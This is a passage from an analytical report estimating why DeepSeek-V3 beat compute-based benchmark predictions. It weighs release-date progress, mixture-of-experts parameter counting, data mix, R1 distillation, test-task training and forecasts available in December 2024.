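$$-21.10 + 0.789 \times 24.52 \approx -1.76,$$

or a raw score of 23%. DeepSeek-V3's reported 75.9% is 1.00 in log-odds, which leaves a gap of about 2.8.

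| Step | Log-odds added | Score reached | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, active count | – | 23% | – |
| Release period | 0.69 | 33% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek as developer | 0.28 | 38% | 2.3 |
| Stored experts, at the total count | 0.99 | 60% | 18 |
| Remainder | 0.79 | 76% | 10 |

The row for stored experts is a high estimate. If we use the geometric mean of the two parameter counts instead, the experts add only 0.50 and the remainder grows to 1.29, or 43 times the compute.

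The estimate in the developer row is the least reliable. Its coefficient of 0.28 has a standard error of 0.22, so DeepSeek might have been no more efficient than a small developer. The coefficient is also probably too low, because the regression seems to use total rather than active parameters.

If the 41-fold spread in efficiency between the main developers' 90th- and 10th-percentile models is symmetrical, the remainder makes DeepSeek-V3 very efficient but not extraordinarily so. The 90th-percentile model would be about $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.4$ times as efficient as the median, and a factor of 10 would put DeepSeek-V3 near the 95th percentile.

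DeepSeek-V3 is an outlier only if the parameter count gives little weight to its inactive experts. In a normal distribution with the same 41-fold spread, about one model in 200 would reach the factor of 43 that the total count gives, and only one in several thousand would reach the factor of 180 that the active count gives. The total count is the fairer comparison, because the spread itself comes from compute figures that seem to use total parameters.

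Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5 and found a wider spread, 186-fold, which would make the 90th percentile about 14 times as efficient as the middle. DeepSeek-V3's factor on that test was 9 using the total parameter count and 470 using the active parameter count, so the conclusion is much the same.

### Release date

The table shows a 7.5-fold gain between two periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The gain depends heavily on the sample. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.2 for the 122 models from major developers, and 51 for the 61 of those with the most compute.

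In the full sample, all of the efficiency gain came before mid-2024, and there was none in the period when DeepSeek-V3 appeared, though the standard errors are too large to rule out another doubling. Still, the timing matters for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, because most of the earlier models in those fits came out in 2024, so the fitted lines already include most of the progress since 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress in a different way. Their first step was to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

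$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores on that benchmark rise, and $\sigma$ the S-curve that turns log-odds into a score. They then related capability to training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b.$$

Here $k$ is the return on compute and $b$ the quality of the methods. To keep the two apart, they estimated $k$ only within families that share a training recipe. Three generations of Llama gave an average of 0.168. With $k$ fixed, they worked out $b$ for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

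$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6 \text{ per year}.$$

The true rate could be very different. Llama 3.1 alone implies a factor of 20 and Llama 2 a factor of 4, and the full range is 1 to 50. Estimating $k$ from all models at once gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models define the frontier. These estimates probably understate progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope for compute includes some of the gain from better methods.

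The 16 models in the log-odds fit for GPQA Diamond came out in late April 2024 on average, eight months before DeepSeek-V3. If a year of progress is equivalent to 6 times the compute, eight months is equivalent to 3.3 times, which raises the prediction from 36% to 38%. A factor of 50 a year would raise it to only 42%, 15 points below the measured score.

Converting the eight months into compute may understate their effect, however. Ho and colleagues also estimate that capability at fixed compute rises by about 0.3 units a year, or 0.2 units in eight months. GPT-4o and the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49% and 58% in Epoch AI's table, differ by the same 0.2 units. On this estimate, release date could explain about 9 of the 21 points.

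The two routes disagree because the GPQA line is flatter than the trend within the Llama families. The average $k$ for those families gives a gain of 0.39 units for ten times the compute, or about 17 GPQA points if 0.2 units corresponds to 9 points. The straight line through all developers' models rises by only 10.8 points for the same increase in compute. With the steeper slope, DeepSeek-V3's lead would be equivalent to around 20 times the compute, rather than 140 or 760 times. This figure is rough because the conversion relies on one pair of models, but it suggests that the larger multiples are high in large part because the lines are flat.

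### DeepSeek's earlier models

DeepSeek-V2's GPQA score measures the developer's advantage more directly than the factor of 2.3 does. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% in Epoch AI's tests, and a forecast starting from that score gave about 48% for DeepSeek-V3, 9 points below its measured score.

DeepSeek's own tests suggest a smaller advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 35.3% for the May version of DeepSeek-V2 and 41.3% for DeepSeek-V2.5, which came out in September. A forecast starting from 35.3% would be 41%, far below the 59.1% that DeepSeek reports for DeepSeek-V3.

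Epoch AI may have tested a newer model than DeepSeek-V2, the one it listed. It accessed the model through DeepSeek's online service under the general name "deepseek-chat", and the 42% score it measured is close to DeepSeek's figure for V2.5. If the model was V2.5, the forecast's starting model was trained with more compute, and the forecast falls to 45%.

DeepSeek's record also can't be added to the effect of stored experts, because DeepSeek-V2 was a mixture-of-experts model and its score already includes whatever the experts contributed.

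### Training data

After DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and programming in its training data, removed more duplicated text and added languages other than English and Chinese. The technical report doesn't give the shares, so nobody outside the company can calculate their effect directly.

The base models' scores offer a clue, since they come before any post-training. DeepSeek's table includes a measure of loss, in bits per byte of ordinary text, that allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Lower is better:

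| Test | DeepSeek-V2 base | Llama 3.1 405B base | DeepSeek-V3 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.606 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MATH | 43.4% | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.4% | 52.8% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.3% | 54.9% | 65.2% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 predicted ordinary text almost as well as Llama 3.1 405B with a twelfth of the training compute, counting only active parameters. The efficiency-leverage formula for mixture-of-experts models also gives a 12-fold compute saving for DeepSeek-V3's architecture, so the architecture could account for most of the difference. Models that predict text equally well should get roughly equal benchmark scores if they learned from similar text. But DeepSeek-V3 scored more than 10 points higher than Llama on mathematics, programming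 and MMLU-Pro, and about the same on the two tests of factual recall.

The comparison with DeepSeek-V2 shows the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly three times as many stored parameters, which should have helped most with recall, but the two factual scores rose by 3 points or less while MATH rose by 18. A training mix with more mathematics and code explains this better than the extra experts do. The evidence is indirect, because the Pile is one particular collection of text and DeepSeek's data contained more Chinese than Meta's.

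Other changes to the training method had small effects. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, DeepSeek's extra token-prediction module raised the MATH score from 38.6% to 39.8%. In a similar test, the new way of balancing work between experts raised it from 37.2% to 39.6%. Each change lowered the MMLU score by about a point.

### Text from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used an internal R1 model in post-training because R1 solved hard problems well. R1's raw answers were often too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or code, on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's. It then used reinforcement learning to train each specialist to check its work as R1 did but write more concisely. Finally, it trained DeepSeek-V3 on the specialists' best answers instead of R1's raw ones.

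The technical report measures the effect on DeepSeek-V2.5, not on DeepSeek-V3 itself:

| DeepSeek-V2.5 | MATH-500 | Average answer length | LiveCodeBench | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without R1 data | 74.6% | 769 tokens | 31.1% | 718 tokens |
| With R1 data | 83.2% | 1,510 tokens | 37.4% | 783 tokens |

The MATH-500 gain from the R1 data is 0.52 in log-odds. If the data helped DeepSeek-V3 as much on MATH Level 5, they explain about a third of the 1.62 log-odds by which the model beat its prediction, or 11 to 13 of the 38 percentage points.

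A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B supports an effect of that size. DeepSeek-V3's base model led Llama's by 0.51 in log-odds on MATH. Its chat model led by 1.18 on MATH-500, where DeepSeek reports 90.2% against Llama's 73.8%. Post-training therefore widened the lead by about 0.67, though some of that may come from other differences in how the two companies post-trained their models.

Part of the benefit came from longer answers. With the R1 data, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote twice as much per mathematics problem. The fitted lines use only training compute, so they leave out this extra computation, which happened after training.

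The effect of distillation on the GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro scores is unknown. DeepSeek concentrated its distillation on mathematics and code, and it published no test of the effect on science questions.

DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of other companies' models. Interconnects mentions the dispute over whether it used outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI forbids competitors to train on. The accusation is hard to prove because ChatGPT's answers are now so common on the web that a developer could collect them unintentionally. If DeepSeek did use such text, some of the score came from compute that OpenAI paid for.

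### Training for the test task

A model can also do well because its training prepared it for a particular kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. The paper distinguishes it from leaking the test questions and doesn't treat it as misconduct. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice science questions to the training data, none of them from GPQA.

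On MMLU, newer models appeared to use compute more efficiently than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same task-relevant training before the test, to adjust for differences in preparation. New and old models then followed the same scaling law. If that holds for the benchmarks used here, much of the apparent improvement in methods captured by the release-period term is better preparation for benchmarks.

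Developers can prepare a model for benchmarks even in pre-training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to extend the scores to the whole collection. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so this is quite different from copying the test. There is no evidence that DeepSeek used such a method, though a larger share of mathematics and code in the training data would have a similar effect.

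Later evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Ho and colleagues compared estimates of models' capabilities from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks those developers had never reported. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, a difference that chance could easily have produced. But the comparison used only benchmarks created since 2024, which excludes GPQA Diamond and MATH, and the result is an average over all developers.

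Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a much larger effect in small mathematics models. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions, treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct. Before this training, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the original by 27 points on average, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared.

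Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were an exception and kept their lead. That makes it more likely that R1's text improved DeepSeek-V3's mathematics, and didn't just make it familiar with the format. The evidence comes only from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which learned from R1 in a simpler way than DeepSeek-V3 did.

Nobody has published this kind of adjustment for DeepSeek-V3, so the size of the effect is unknown. Leaked test questions could also have raised its scores. METR checked GPQA and found no sign of this, but Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training data and tests. On recent competition problems, from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, DeepSeek-V3 scored 39%, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B both scored 23%. This is some evidence against memorisation, but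 not against training for competition mathematics in general.

### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek-V3 was "on-trend at best". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year. He said American companies had developed the competing models about a year earlier, so DeepSeek-V3 should have cost about a quarter as much. He also judged it worse than those models by the equivalent of a factor of two, so a model costing an eighth as much would be exactly on trend.

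The arithmetic depends on the exact cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic hasn't published. Amodei said only that it was a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times DeepSeek's \$5.6 million is about \$45 million, so if Sonnet cost \$30 million, DeepSeek-V3 was more expensive than the trend implied. Amodei also had an interest in the conclusion, since his essay defends export controls on chips and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

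Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called DeepSeek-V3 extremely good for the compute it used compared with its peers, probably including some closed models. He listed five possible reasons, without saying which mattered most: a memory-saving form of attention, the extra token-prediction module, the efficient mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit training, and custom communication between GPUs.

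Only some of these techniques can explain a high score for a given number of operations. Eight-bit arithmetic and faster communication let DeepSeek perform the same operations in fewer GPU-hours, and the form of attention mainly saves memory. These savings help explain the low cost that Amodei was discussing, but not why the model scored above a prediction based on FLOP. The token-prediction module had only a small effect in DeepSeek's tests, so the expert design is the strongest candidate on the list.

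A commentator in an online discussion guessed that pre-training had become only about three times as efficient since GPT-4, measured by the compute needed to reach the same loss on the same data. Better data and post-training also raise benchmark scores, but the commentator expected those gains to run out and thought they made progress in pre-training look faster than it was.

DeepSeek-V3 may have been an exception to the threefold estimate. DeepSeek trained it on 10 to 20 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per active parameter. The commentator thought that a model with the same architecture but a better balance of parameters and tokens could have matched it with about 40% less compute, and that nobody knew how the recipe would perform at a larger scale.

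These estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency | Gain over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score for a given compute | 7.5 times in about 20 months | 2.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 times a year | 3.3 times |
| Amodei | Cost of a given capability | 4 times a year | 2.5 times |
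| Forum commentator | Loss from pre-training | 3 times since GPT-4 | 1.5 times |

None of these rates comes close to the factor of 140 or 760 from the GPQA lines. If the steeper slope within the Llama families is right, the gap to explain is only a factor of about 20. Eight months of progress at the rate from Ho and colleagues gives a factor of 3.3, and counting the stored experts by the geometric-mean rule gives another 4.3. Multiplied together, these give about 14, which would explain most of the gap. The two overlap somewhat, because the spread of mixture-of-experts models is part of general progress. Whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend therefore depends mainly on how steeply scores rise with compute, which the data aren't enough to determine.

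Amodei and Lambert were also comparing DeepSeek-V3 with different models. Amodei had the leading closed models in mind, most of which are missing from the data used to fit the lines. If the developers of those models were as efficient as DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 could be normal for a leading laboratory and still score far above a line fitted mostly to open-weight models.

### What a forecaster could have known in December 2024

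Before the release, a forecaster could have known about DeepSeek's record, its use of mixture-of-experts models and the ongoing improvement in methods. The next table starts from the scores of DeepSeek's earlier models, adds the effect of DeepSeek-V3's larger number of active parameters, and then adds improvement in methods since each earlier model, at a factor of 6 a year.

| Benchmark | Earlier model's score | With more compute | With later methods | DeepSeek-V3 |
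|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42% (DeepSeek-V2) | 48% | 53% | 57% |
| MATH Level 5 | 46% (DeepSeek-V2.5) | 50% | 54% | 65% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.2% (DeepSeek-V2.5) | 70% | 74% | 75.9% |

The forecasts miss by 4, 11 and 2 points, compared with 21, 38 and 38 for the lines through all developers' models. Most of what made DeepSeek-V3 surprising was already true of its predecessors. The factor of 6 comes from 2025, but using Amodei's factor of 4 would lower each forecast by only about a point. The GPQA forecast is the least certain, because it falls to 47% if Epoch AI's 42% is actually for V2.5.

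The largest miss is in mathematics, where the R1 data should have helped most. Adding the 0.52 from DeepSeek's test on V2.5 raises that forecast from 54% to 66%, one point above the measured score. The close match is partly luck, given how widely models' scores vary on this benchmark. A forecaster also couldn't have made this adjustment before the technical report was released alongside the model. The report also disclosed the change in the data mix, but not the figures needed to predict its effect.

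An official who knew only the model's compute and release date could have adjusted the forecast only for general progress. That adjustment would have raised the GPQA Diamond forecast from 36% to between 38% and 45%.
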